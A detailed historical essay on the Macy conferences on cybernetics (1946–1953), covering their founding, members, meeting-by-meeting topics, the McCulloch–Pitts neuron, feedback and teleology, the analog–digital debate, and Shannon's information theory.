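# The Macy Conferences on Cybernetics, 1946–1953: Participants, Sessions and Outcomes

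## Why the meetings were called and how they were run

The Macy conferences on cybernetics were ten small meetings at which mathematicians, engineers, brain scientists, psychiatrists and anthropologists discussed feedback, information and the mind. The first took place in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946, and the last in Princeton from 22 to 24 April 1953. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for them, and Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist who wanted a theory of how brains work, chaired all ten. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave it that name in a 1948 book, after the group had met five times.

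Kate Macy Ladd endowed the Macy Foundation, which is unrelated to the department store, in 1930 in memory of her father. Its purpose was to advance medicine, yet it paid for mathematicians and anthropologists to meet. The American Society for Cybernetics, in *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, traces this interest to two men. Lawrence K. Frank, who promoted research on child development, had been a senior executive of the foundation in the late 1930s. Frank Fremont-Smith, whose career Lawrence Frank had fostered, ran its medical office. Both had long been interested in homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady. Cannon's chief collaborator, the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, brought them the idea that started the series.

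### The meeting of May 1942

In May 1942 Fremont-Smith held an invitation-only meeting of about twenty people on "cerebral inhibition". The agenda had two topics, hypnosis and the conditioned reflex, but neither had much influence on what followed. Participants instead remembered Rosenblueth's account of work he was doing with Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Some machines and all animals behave as if they were pursuing goals, and Rosenblueth proposed to explain this behavior by a loop in which the result of one action guides the next. Scientists had long distrusted explanations by purpose because they seem to make a future event, reaching the goal, the cause of a present one, whereas Rosenblueth's explanation relied only on the present and the immediate past.

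McCulloch heard him, as did Frank, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Mead later claimed that she was too absorbed to notice she had broken a tooth. Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann were not there. Both became famous in connection with the conferences, but Whitaker (2003) points out in *The Macy Conferences*, an essay disputing the legends about the series, that neither did much to set it up. Accounts differ on how formal the occasion was. The American Society for Cybernetics describes a presentation that held the whole room's attention. Bateson recalled in 1976 that most of the talk about feedback took place over lunch, but Mead immediately contradicted him, saying that she had sat elsewhere at lunch and had heard it in the meeting.

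Several of the listeners had already been thinking about loops. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, McCulloch recalls seeing many patients with Parkinsonian tremor in the late 1920s, when he was a young doctor at Bellevue Hospital in New York. He and a fellow intern argued over whether the tremor was a vicious circle in the signals running from the spinal cord to the muscle and back, or whether something in the brain set the rhythm. Kubie had published a theoretical paper in 1930 on waves of excitation that travel round closed circuits in the nervous system, though McCulloch missed it at the time. Bateson had described exchanges among the Iatmul of New Guinea in which each side's conduct provokes more of the same from the other, so that the loop escalates instead of settling as Rosenblueth's did.

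During the war, Bateson went to Asia and the Pacific, while Rosenblueth returned to Harvard and McCulloch to the University of Illinois. (The American Society for Cybernetics says both men went to MIT, but the affiliations printed on their 1943 papers are evidence against this.) McCulloch began pressing Fremont-Smith for a follow-up meeting almost immediately. Within days of coming home in 1945, Bateson asked Fremont-Smith for the same thing and learned that a conference was already being planned, with McCulloch as chairman. The initial plan covered only biology, neurophysiology and mathematics, the fields nearest to McCulloch's own work. Bateson recommended adding people from the social and behavioral sciences, and Fremont-Smith agreed, which contributed much to the unusual mix of participants at the March 1946 meeting.

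### Purpose as feedback

Two papers published in 1943 gave the group its shared ideas. One was the printed version of what Rosenblueth had presented in 1942. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces this paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it left Wiener thinking about systems that act to reduce the difference between their current state and a desired one.

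*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behavior, which it defines as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Behavior is active if the thing itself supplies the energy. Active behavior is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully. A clock does not, because its movement is not directed to a final condition, even though its maker had a purpose.

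Feedback is the return of part of a system's output to its input. Positive feedback adds to the incoming signal, as it may in an amplifier. Negative feedback reduces the system's deviation from some state, so only negative feedback corrects errors. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the old philosophical word "teleological" for purpose controlled by feedback. A teleological mechanism is therefore one whose behavior looks purposeful because feedback steers it toward a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that teleology had fallen into discredit because philosophers thought it required a cause that comes after its effect. The torpedo needs no such cause, because its present error steers it.

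How strongly a system corrects its errors matters as much as whether it corrects them. If a machine starts 10 units from its goal and at each step measures its deviation and removes half of it, the deviation falls to 5, then 2.5, and so on toward zero. If it instead corrects by 2.5 times the deviation, it always moves toward the goal but overshoots by more each time. It first moves 25 units, to −15, then 37.5 units back, to 22.5, and then to −33.75. In general, a correction of *k* times the deviation leaves (1 − *k*) times the old deviation, so the error shrinks toward zero only if *k* is between 0 and 2.

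Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in the clinic. A patient with disease of the cerebellum, the part of the brain behind and below the main hemispheres, may show nothing wrong at rest. But when the patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass comes near, until the water spills. They suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They based this on a striking likeness between two kinds of wobble, but reported no experiment that could distinguish their explanation from another.

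"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also describes a class of purposeful behavior without feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast to correct its course. The paper reconciles the two by requiring only that signals from the goal arrive "at some time", and the snake gets its signal before it strikes. But if taking aim is enough to count, the requirement is very weak.

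In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth and colleagues find the same broad classes of behavior in machines and organisms, and no qualitative difference "so far". They insist, however, that the two differ deeply in how they work inside. A television receiver, for example, builds its picture by scanning points one after another, about 20 million a second, while a human eye uses some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at the same time. Pickering's claim that the paper erased the difference between machines, animals and humans is therefore nearly right, but only for behavior seen from outside.

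The group also took up the wider notion of circular causality, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. The temperature of a room switches the heater, for example, and the heater changes the temperature. Circular causality covers more than negative feedback, since it includes Bateson's escalating quarrels as well as thermostats. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* deliberately leaves questions of causality aside, but the organizers called the first meeting "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". A later survey of the subject, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, explains that so broad a title was thinkable because the circuit carried information, and considerations of energy were immaterial. A thermostat supplies a signal rather than heat, and a signal can travel along a wire or a nerve, or through a conversation.

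### Nerve cells as logic

The other paper was *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a young mathematician. It reduces the nerve cell to a few assumptions. The cell either fires or stays silent. It fires when the number of inputs active at the same time reaches a fixed threshold, but any active inhibitory input prevents it from firing. Each connection delays the signal by one step, and the wiring does not change.

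A McCulloch–Pitts neuron with two inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 2 fires only if both inputs were active one step earlier, so it computes the logical AND. If the threshold is lowered to 1, either input is enough, and the neuron computes OR. If the threshold stays at 1 and B is made inhibitory, it computes "A and not B". By joining such neurons, McCulloch and Pitts could build a net for any logical condition on past inputs within a fixed period, provided the condition is false when all the inputs are inactive.

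Their worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but feels only cold from the start if it touches for longer. In their net, the "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. A cold touch that lasts one step therefore sets off the heat cell and not the cold cell. The net's output depends on its wiring as well as on the world, and McCulloch took this to be a result about knowledge as well as about skin sensation.

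Closed loops give a net memory. If a cell with threshold 1 receives its own output as an input, one pulse from outside makes it fire, and each firing causes another at the next step until something stops it. The loop then records that a pulse arrived, but not when. McCulloch and Pitts also showed that a net with a tape, and the means to read and move it, can compute exactly what can be computed by a Turing machine, the idealized computer Alan Turing had used to define computation in the 1930s. Near the end of the paper, they use loops to explain purpose: a system behaves purposively if it responds to the difference between incoming signals and activity within its own net so as to reduce that difference. Unlike Rosenblueth's loop, which ran through the outside world, this one could lie entirely inside the head.

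McCulloch and Pitts partly invite readers to take the paper as a claim that brains are built this way, though they are careful about learning. They prove that a loop can stand in for a connection that changes with experience, but they deny that this formal equivalence is a factual explanation. They thought that temporary changes in a cell's responsiveness depend on continuous changes in its threshold, and so on chemistry and electricity that the calculus leaves out.

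That reservation concerns the distinction between analog and digital, which the group would argue about for years. McCulloch defined the terms by how a device represents a number. An analog device uses a continuous quantity, such as a length or a voltage, and a digital device uses a configuration of separate stable states. A slide rule is analog and an abacus is digital. The McCulloch–Pitts neuron is digital by design because it either fires or does not. Whether a living neuron is also digital was an empirical question that theorems about idealized cells could not settle.

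### The foundation's format

In a statement, Fremont-Smith set out his plan for meetings of this kind, which the foundation used in many branches of medicine. A group should have at most 25 people. One or two talks a day were enough, because they were meant to start a discussion and listeners were encouraged to interrupt. Nobody's authority was to count for much. *The Macy Conferences*, by the American Society for Cybernetics, reports that he told the members in March 1946, "Each group, when it comes together, is an experiment." He said that if the meeting excited them enough, the foundation would plan more.

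A conference normally lasted two full days. Fremont-Smith sat in and occasionally acted as referee. He meant to admit no more than five guests to a meeting, and the first had only one. His standard plan was for a group to hold five annual meetings. The cybernetics group met twice a year at first, so it held its first five meetings within two years, and then held five more at yearly intervals.

Mead remembered McCulloch, the chairman, as very autocratic. She said that he brought people into the conference and then kept them from talking, and that he told the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard to wait until the following year. Bateson agreed that McCulloch had a plan, covering some five years, for what the group had to say first and what could come only later, but thought him an awfully good chairman in many ways because he knew what the subject was about. Firm control over who gets a session is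 compatible with free interruption during it.

### The founding core group

The core group started with 21 regular members, whom the foundation invited to every meeting. The grouping below uses the American Society for Cybernetics' labels for their fields, with some neighboring fields merged.

| Field | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and engineering | Julian Bigelow, John von Neumann, Walter Pitts, Leonard Savage, Norbert Wiener |
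| Physiology and brain science | Gerhardt von Bonin, Ralph Gerard, Rafael Lorente de Nó, Warren McCulloch, Arturo Rosenblueth |
| Psychology and psychiatry | Molly Harrower, Heinrich Klüver, Lawrence Kubie, Kurt Lewin |
| Anthropology, sociology and other social science | Gregory Bateson, Lawrence Frank, Paul Lazarsfeld, Margaret Mead |
| Ecology | G. Evelyn Hutchinson |
| Philosophy | F. S. C. Northrop |
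| Medicine (for the foundation) | Frank Fremont-Smith |

Whitaker, who also counts the guests of later years, finds that most participants came from two broad camps, the neurological sciences and psychology, and that the fiercest debates set one or both of them against the mathematicians and engineers. The founding list already leans that way, with nine of its 21 members studying the brain and mind. Whitaker adds that most of the psychologists who came over the years worked on psychotherapy or social life, so an argument that began with a machine had to be extended to human neurosis with few intermediate subjects to connect the two.

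The gaps in the membership are odder. Members soon recommended the new ideas to economics and political science, yet the group included neither field. McCulloch's file *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946) is indexed under the economist Oskar Morgenstern, among others, but he is not on the March 1946 roster. Physics and chemistry had no member either, and Hutchinson was the only biologist from outside medicine. Engineers had been analyzing feedback for a couple of decades by 1946, but the founding group had only one engineer, Bigelow.

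## The first five meetings, 1946–1948

The group changed the title of its series twice during the first five meetings. The American Society for Cybernetics compiled most of the details below from later histories.

| Meeting | Title | Guests | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 8–9 March 1946 | Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems | Bremer | Computers and nerve cells, self-regulation, learning, neurosis, recognition of form |
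| 2: 17–18 October 1946 | Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems | Livingston | "Field" and "Gestalt", communication among ants, muscle rhythms |
| 3: 13–14 March 1947 | Same as meeting 2 | Ackerman, Erikson, Festinger, Fitch, Kluckhohn, Lloyd | Child psychiatry, a scanning theory of vision |
| 4: 23–24 October 1947 | Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems | Bender, García Ramos, Kluckhohn, Köhler, Teuber | Köhler's field theory, continuous and discrete accounts of the brain |
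| 5: 18–19 March 1948 | Same as meeting 4 | Delbrück, von Domarus, Jakobson, Lee, Lotz, Morris | Language, order and chaos, pecking orders |

No transactions exist for these meetings, so what is known about them comes from McCulloch's summaries, from letters, and from recollections such as those the physicist turned historian Steve Heims gathered decades later for *The Cybernetics Group* (1991). *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, which McCulloch prepared for the 1953 meeting, arranges the topics logically rather than by date, so the year of several exchanges is uncertain.

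### March 1946

In the winter of 1943–44, Wiener and von Neumann gathered engineers, physiologists and mathematicians at Princeton to explain their problems to one another. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) calls that group the nucleus of the Macy meetings, and recalls that the first meeting consisted largely of teaching papers by people who had been at Princeton. So although the two men did little to set up the series, as Whitaker points out, they had already brought together many of its first speakers.

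Von Neumann opened with the state of digital computers and Lorente de Nó with the state of neurophysiology. In Wiener's account, the two subjects belonged together because a neuron's all-or-none discharge matches the choice of a binary digit, and a synapse, the junction between nerve cells, works like a computer's switching element. McCulloch then presented to the group the logical neurons and memory loops of his 1943 paper with Pitts.

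Gerard objected that the brain works much more by analog than by digital means. McCulloch later explained the engineering considerations. Adding a wire to an abacus gives it another decimal place, even if the wire is no better made than the rest, whereas adding a second slide rule does not make the first more precise. But a digital device can go wrong in any digit, including the leading one, while analog errors tend to fall in the last place. These are good reasons for building a computer one way or the other, but they did not address Gerard's point about brains, which he raised again in 1950.

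In the second session, Wiener surveyed self-regulating machines, and Rosenblueth discussed purposive behavior much as he had in 1942. Bateson told the group that the social sciences lacked sound theory, and drew on his 1930s fieldwork to distinguish learning from learning to learn. A rat learns when it masters a maze, and has also learned to learn if it masters each new maze faster than the last. Bateson asked whether a computer could do either, and how.

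The question was awkward for a theory whose neurons had fixed wiring. By the autumn McCulloch had a partial answer, which he published in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. In his proposal, one cell can make a second cell fire, and a third cell is not quite able to. If the third is active while the first is firing the second, the connection from the third to the second grows until the third can fire it alone. A bell that rings whenever food arrives would then come to produce the response to food. The rule explains ordinary conditioning, but not how an animal gets better at learning.

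Kubie spoke about neurosis, especially compulsive repetition. According to McCulloch, Kubie held that the core of every neurosis was a process repeating in a closed loop. Lorente de Nó had demonstrated such loops in nystagmus, a rhythmic eye movement that continues long after its stimulus has stopped, but it is a long step from eye movements to compulsions. In support of that step, McCulloch cites a doctor in Lyon who treated hallucinated voices by having the cortex that serves facial sensation removed on both sides. When McCulloch last heard, the voices had been gone for 18 months. The surgery might have cut a loop, or it might have removed tissue that produced the voices without one. Kubie's Freudian references to mental "energy" also started a quarrel over psychoanalysis that ran through the whole series.

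Northrop, the only philosopher, proposed deriving an ethics from science. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, his proposal attracted little interest and he rarely spoke at later meetings.

### Social scientists and short records

Lazarsfeld suggested a separate meeting to introduce social theorists to the new ideas, and Bateson organized one for September 1946 under the title "Teleological Mechanisms in Society". Wiener describes the plan as a small meeting to explain the mathematics in simple language to people with less training in it. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton came, though neither attended any of the ten main conferences. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn also came and was later a guest at two of the main conferences.

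Wiener offered the group a way to find causes in records kept over time. The method is to shift one record against another and look for the delay at which they match best. If each country's arms spending follows its rival's spending from the year before, the correlations suggest a feedback loop. The records must be somewhat irregular, because when both rise and fall in the same perfectly regular rhythm, it is impossible to tell which follows the other. Members of the group thought that loops might explain market fluctuations, arms races, and the banter that leads boys or roosters to fight.

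Wiener doubted that his method suited social problems, because the records are too short. In *Cybernetics*, he argues that steelmaking before and after the Bessemer process are statistically different industries, so combining their figures in a longer table does not improve the evidence. He compares this to a lens, which resolves finer detail when it is wider only if the glass is uniform throughout. Bateson and Mead thought social questions were pressing and urged him to give much of his energy to them, but he declined, though he sympathized.

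McCulloch was more hopeful. Immediately after the October meeting, Lawrence Frank arranged a conference on teleological mechanisms at the New York Academy of Sciences to bring the ideas to a wider audience. The speakers included Wiener, Hutchinson and Livingston, who had been a guest at the second meeting. In his closing paper, *A Recapitulation of the Theory*, McCulloch asked social scientists to collect long runs of data and acknowledged that this would take years. Wiener's objection is harder to meet, because society changes while the data are being collected.

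Accounts seem to conflict on whether an economist ever attended. Wiener calls Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author on the theory of games, "our adviser" on economic theory and lists him among those who attended. The American Society for Cybernetics states that no economist or political scientist came to any of the ten conferences, and Morgenstern appears on neither its core roster nor its guest lists. He probably never attended. He could have advised the group without being there, and his name in the index to McCulloch's file on the first meeting could reflect correspondence.

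### An experiment on cats

Rosenblueth and Wiener brought to the October meeting a testable calculation about feedback in a living body, which the group had lacked until then. That summer in Mexico City they had cut the attachment of a cat's thigh muscle, fixed the muscle to a lever under known tension, and recorded clonus, a rhythmic contraction that a tap can set off. The signal travels from the muscle to the spinal cord and back, so clonus looks like a corrective loop that keeps overshooting. They measured how single pulses passed through each part of the loop, then calculated the rhythm of the contractions using engineers' methods for oscillating feedback systems.

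The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions a second. Observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly lay between 12 and 17. The agreement is good, though less decisive than Wiener suggests when he calls it excellent. The engineers' methods assume that effects add up in proportion to their causes, which was roughly true here only when Wiener and Rosenblueth replaced the number of nerve impulses with its logarithm. They had also worked in a hurry, and Wiener wrote that their planned experiments might refute the result. Other members were short of time too, and McCulloch recalls that they could seldom collect enough data in the six months between meetings.

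### How does a brain recognize a square?

In March 1946, Klüver asked the group how people see an object as constant while its image on the eye keeps changing. He thought that feedback had something to do with it, but psychology had no good model of how a brain recognizes form. The subject was central to Gestalt psychology. A Gestalt is a perceived whole, such as a shape or a melody, that people recognize even when its parts change. Wiener asked what mechanism lets us recognize a square whatever its position, size or orientation.

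The brain has too few nerve cells to recognize patterns in the simplest way, with a separate cell for each one. McCulloch estimated that it has about 10 billion cells. The eye has more than 100 million light receptors, each either signaling or not at any moment, so it has at least 2 to the power of 100 million possible states.

In October 1946 the main group tried to clarify the words "field" and "Gestalt", as participants at the September meeting had requested. Members asked Harrower to explain "field", but she demurred because her teacher Kurt Koffka and his fellow Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler held different views. Lewin then spoke at length about his own version. He used "field" to mean a person's whole situation as that person experiences it, including goals that attract and obstacles that repel. Köhler, who belonged to the same school, used it to mean electric currents in the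 brain. Lewin's version could help explain conduct, but it did not address the question of the square.

The members put off further discussion until Köhler could come. Bateson and Northrop both wrote to McCulloch with misgivings. Bateson feared that a quarrel within one discipline would take over the conference, and Northrop wanted to stay with neurophysiology and mathematics. Köhler was due to attend the March 1947 meeting, but he cancelled after Lewin died shortly before it.

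McCulloch and Pitts had their own answer by then. According to Wiener, McCulloch had been designing a machine to let blind people read print by ear. Turning letters into tones was easy, but a letter had to make much the same sound in large type as in small, so his device read each letter at a set of magnifications. Von Bonin saw the device's diagram and asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the visual cortex, and McCulloch and Pitts developed the idea into a theory of vision.

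In their theory, the brain puts an image through every permitted change, such as a set of enlargements, and computes a result that is the same whichever version it started from. A ring of four cells illustrates the principle, with 1 for an active cell, 0 for a silent one, and shifts around the ring as the permitted changes. The pattern 1100 passes through 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001, and the first two cells are both active in one of the four. Starting from 0110 gives the same four patterns in a different order, so the score is still one in four. The pattern 1010 scores zero because no shift makes its first two cells active together. The score therefore distinguishes neighboring pairs from opposite pairs, regardless of where on the ring they lie. McCulloch also describes a second route, in which feedback moves the image into a standard position before the brain identifies it.

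The evidence for such a scan was thin. Based on the number of synapses in the chain, one full scan would take about a tenth of a second, roughly the period of the brain's alpha rhythm. The match is suggestive, but nobody had observed a brain performing the scan.

Köhler finally spoke in October 1947. He proposed that currents spread through the cortex as through a continuous conductor, and that the form a person sees corresponds to the overall pattern of these currents. Because a change in one part of the pattern alters the whole, the theory offers a natural explanation for why the look of a part depends on its surroundings. Pitts and McCulloch objected that the theory had no empirical basis, and a long argument followed over whether to describe the brain in continuous or discrete terms.

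In writing, McCulloch objects more specifically that Köhler's currents are conserved, whereas real tissue has sources and sinks, and that they would have to pervade areas of cortex that are anatomically separate. *A Recapitulation of the Theory*, written a year before the talk, adds that the eye discards most of the picture before any of it reaches the cortex, since only about a million fibers leave each eye. The deepest objection is that fields merely multiply particulars. A pattern of currents for a large square is one more large square, inside the head, and something still has to recognize it. A Gestalt psychologist could answer that the relations within the pattern stay the same when it is enlarged, but the brain would still need a way to detect those relations, which McCulloch and Pitts were trying to specify.

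Pitts and McCulloch's theory also had gaps. Their scan handles only a fixed list of changes, such as enlargement and rotation, and these don't turn a well-written letter into a badly written one. Scanning alone also doesn't explain why a part looks different in different surroundings, which was the strong point of Köhler's theory. McCulloch granted that the Gestalt psychologists' observations were invaluable and that they were right that a perceived form is not the sum of its parts. Even a single nerve cell responds to a combination if it fires only when two signals coincide.

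Harrower and Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist attending as a guest, were dismayed at the reception Köhler got. The American Society for Cybernetics reports that Harrower threatened to resign and that colleagues persuaded her to stay, though she had left by the sixth meeting. Teuber joined the core group. Klüver, who had first raised the problem, missed Köhler's talk. In 1950 he complained that fields and digital nets were both too abstract to explain seeing.

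### The value anomaly

The psychiatrists and psychologists also wanted a common measure of human desires, something like price in a market. Kubie brought up the urgency of needs such as air, drink, food and sleep. He said that the most urgent need gets the simplest response, while the least urgent leaves room for elaborate play. McCulloch replied that there might be no common measure.

McCulloch's *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), which predates the conferences, explains why an animal's choices may not fit any single scale of value. If values are amounts of one thing, then anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. But six neurons can form three feedback loops, each serving one aim, in which activity in loop A inhibits loop B, B inhibits C, and C inhibits A. The animal then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its choices are consistent,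 but no scale of value can reproduce them. McCulloch called this the value anomaly. He noted that a ranked set of loops can be drawn on flat paper with no lines crossing, while the circular set needs either one crossing or the surface of a doughnut.

McCulloch told the group that such a net, if organized at random, would show the anomaly half the time. The figure looks wrong. If a separate coin toss decides which loop inhibits the other in each of the three pairs, there are eight equally likely nets. Six correspond to the six ways of ranking three things, and the other two are circular, one in each direction, so the anomaly would appear a quarter of the time.

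McCulloch does not explain his figure of one half, but his 1952 paper *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* offers a likely source. In it he assumes that A already inhibits B and B already inhibits C, and observes that "two possibilities arise" for the link between A and C. One gives a ranking and the other a circle. If both are equally likely, the chance of a circle is one half, but only because he has already fixed two links in a chain. If A instead inhibited both B and C, the link between B and C could not make a circle.

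Animals do not necessarily behave this way just because a net can. McCulloch's main example of animals that do was rats. He said at the New York Academy of Sciences that rats deprived of food and sex could reach a state in which almost all of them preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. He named no experimenter, either then or in 1952. He had also found a circular preference more than twenty years before the talk, when he asked people to compare divided rectangles in pairs, but he could not make sense of it at the time.

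Chickens might have supplied better evidence, because a pecking order can also be circular. At the fifth meeting, Pitts presented a mathematical model of how pecking orders form. Ten hens make 120 possible groups of three, so if chance alone decided who pecks whom, about 30 of those groups should be circular. A count well below 30 would mean that something other than chance ranks the hens, but nobody had adequate counts. McCulloch recalls that by then the members were so tired of far-flung uses of feedback that they agreed to try to drop the subject for the rest of the conference.

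### Erikson and Delbrück

Two guests who might have joined the core group did not stay. One of them, Erik Erikson, a psychoanalyst who studied childhood, spoke on child psychiatry in March 1947. Bateson and Hutchinson wanted him as a regular member, but others thought his approach lacked rigor and blocked his membership. Erikson himself was uncomfortable with how much the group talked about machines.

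Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to genetics, came to the fifth meeting in the spring of 1948 because von Neumann, who was interested in self-reproducing machines, had pressed for a geneticist. Delbrück never returned. "It was vacuous in the extreme and positively inane," he told Heims. The American Society for Cybernetics dates the remark to the 1960s, at least a dozen years after the meeting, so his annoyance may have grown by then. The program probably added to it. Mead and Bateson had given the whole first day to language, and the second went largely to Wiener on order and chaos, Pitts on chickens, and Dorothy Lee, an anthropologist, on the concept of "I".

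## The last five meetings, 1949–1953

From 1949 the group met once a year. Edited volumes, the Transactions, preserve the discussions of 1949 to 1952 and the papers of 1953.

| Meeting | Guests | Main papers and talks |
|---|---|---|
| 6: 24–25 March 1949 | Abramson, Liddell, Lindsley, Lloyd, Mettler, Stroud, von Foerster | Stroud on perception, Kubie on neurosis, von Foerster on memory, Wiener on artificial aids to the senses |
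| 7: 23–24 March 1950 | Licklider, McLardy, Shannon, Stroud, Werner | Gerard on digital ideas of the brain, Licklider on distorted speech, Shannon on the redundancy of English, Mead on learning languages, Kubie on symbols |
| 8: 15–16 March 1951 | Birch, Bowman, MacKay, Richards, Rioch, Shannon | Bavelas on small groups, Richards on language, Birch on animal communication, Shannon's maze-solver, MacKay on information, Savage on decisions |
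| 9: 20–21 March 1952 | Ashby, Bowman, Luce, Monnier, Quastler, Remond, Torre, Wiesner, Young | Bateson on humor, Kubie on emotions, Ashby on homeostasis and chess, Gerard on excitation and inhibition, Quastler on cells |
| 10: 22–24 April 1953 | Amassian, Bar-Hillel, Bowman, Chao, Droogleever-Fortuyn, Quastler, Shannon, Walter | Walter on the brain, Bar-Hillel on semantic information, Chao on meaning in language |

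The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* has definitive guest lists, but no definitive record of which regular members were absent. For example, it lists Bateson as absent from the 1951 meeting, while another account lists him as present at all ten conferences.

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, came to the 1949 meeting to present a theory of memory based on quantum mechanics. The members received it politely, invited him to join, and made him editor of the proceedings, allegedly so that he could practice his English. He found the long title of the series daunting and proposed "cybernetics", the name Wiener had recently given the subject. The members agreed enthusiastically. Von Foerster later recalled that Wiener was so touched that he left the room to hide his tears. From 1950 the old title served as a subtitle.

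### Is the brain digital?

The 1949 meeting opened with a message from von Neumann, who was absent. He had calculated that the brain has too few neurons and connections to account for what people can do, and he suggested that some of the brain's processing happens in the chemistry within neurons. The message pleased the physiologists, but McCulloch defended the all-or-none neuron of his 1943 paper, and Pitts ended the debate by showing that von Neumann's calculation was invalid. Pitts's result removed one argument against the model but did not show that real neurons are simple switches.

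Gerard reopened the question in 1950, repeating his 1946 view that the brain works more by analog than by digital means. He accepted that a nerve impulse is all-or-none, but he thought that much of the brain's work depended on its smoothly varying electrical potentials and chemical conditions.

McCulloch and Pitts could accept the smooth variation and still defend their model. If chemistry gradually lowers the threshold of a two-input cell from 2 to 1, the cell computes AND until the threshold reaches 1, and then it computes OR. The chemistry varies continuously, but the cell computes only AND or OR, so most of the variation makes no difference to the next cell. The defense is weaker where a nerve signals the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires, because a rate of firing can represent a continuous quantity.

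McCulloch had made a more general defense in a letter to Teuber in December 1947. Teuber had written that a robot might do everything a nervous system does, but by different methods. McCulloch replied that he wanted a theory general enough to cover both, and that such a theory could not show that both used the same mechanism. That is a fair answer to Teuber, but it gives up the claim that Gerard was attacking. But in the same letter, McCulloch also cited colleagues who had recognized parts of the human cortex in his circuit diagrams for robots, which is an argument that the mechanisms are the same.

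The debate frustrated many participants. Bateson reminded them of the quarrel over Köhler in 1947 and asked for a clear distinction between "analog" and "digital". McCulloch's definitions would have helped, since they concern how a device represents a number. A threshold that drifts with blood chemistry is continuous, but it is analog only if the brain uses it to represent something. Gerard therefore needed to show that smooth variation carried information, and McCulloch and Pitts that it did not, but neither side had the measurements to do so.

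Gerard was also worried about the group's conduct. He called it the most provocative group he belonged to and said he owed more new ideas to its meetings than to any similar experience. But *the slippery cliff* (McCarty, 2022) quotes him as saying that the members had begun in an "as if" spirit, in which anyone could offer a guess, and had then moved rather sharply to an "is" idiom. He said their claims had hardly changed, but they now presented guesses as facts. In a group drawn from so many fields, he said, listeners cannot tell a speaker's facts from guesses unless the speaker labels them. He thought the group had an even greater duty to make this distinction for outsiders, because its statements could give "a spurious certainty to a credulous audience".

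According to the American Society for Cybernetics, articles in *Time* and other magazines had prompted much of this by presenting the group as leading the way to a coming fusion of man and machine. Gerard also warned against relying on mathematical models that no experiment could test. In 1952 Bigelow, an engineer, similarly told the social scientists that their fascination with mathematics was a trap.

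### Does information include meaning?

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, first attended in 1950. His measure, selective information, depends on how far a message narrows the set of possible messages. A yes-or-no answer that halves a set of equally likely possibilities supplies one bit. Picking one of eight equally likely letters takes three such answers, or three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Picking one of 26 equally likely ones takes the base-2 logarithm of 26, or about 4.7 bits.

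Letters in real English carry less information, because a reader can partly predict them. E is common, H often follows T, and U nearly always follows Q. Shannon took account of such patterns over stretches of up to eight letters and estimated about 2.3 bits per letter. That is 0.49 of the 4.7 bits, so the redundancy of English, the share of a message that could be removed or predicted without losing information, is about one half. The estimate doesn't depend on meaning, and someone who knew no English could make it by counting letters, although the American Society for Cybernetics calls it an analysis of "semantic redundancy".

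Redundancy helps explain why listeners can still understand speech after a circuit has badly distorted it, a result that the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider presented at the same meeting. The discussion of his talk soon moved to the emotional tone of voices and the speech of parrots, and Mead asked whether understanding distorted speech was a kind of translation. Selective information was not designed to answer such questions about what a voice conveys. John Stroud, a guest from the US Naval Electronic Laboratory, observed that Shannon was entitled to define his terms as he wished, but that listeners had to remember that he had done so. Once someone has decided what the signal is, everything else in the received message counts as noise, so a telephone engineer may dismiss as noise a tremor in the voice that a psychiatrist may want to hear above all.

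In 1951 Alex Bavelas, a social psychologist who had joined the core group in 1948, described game-like experiments on how small groups communicate. Bavelas had started as a follower of Gestalt psychology and was moving toward the stricter vocabulary of information theory. Shannon told him that he did not see "too close a connection" between Bavelas's use of "information" and his own. An engineer looks for the best way to encode a message, whereas the people in Bavelas's groups had to decide what to send and to whom. Shannon suggested treating information in a person's mind separately, using the "subjective probabilities" that the person assigns to the possible messages.

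The same remark can give two listeners different amounts of information, depending on how likely each already thought it was to be true. Suppose a colleague says "It's raining" to two people. One sits in a windowless office and had put the chance of rain at one in four, so the remark supplies 2 bits. The other is watching the rain through a window and was already 99 percent sure of it, so the remark supplies about 0.014 bits.

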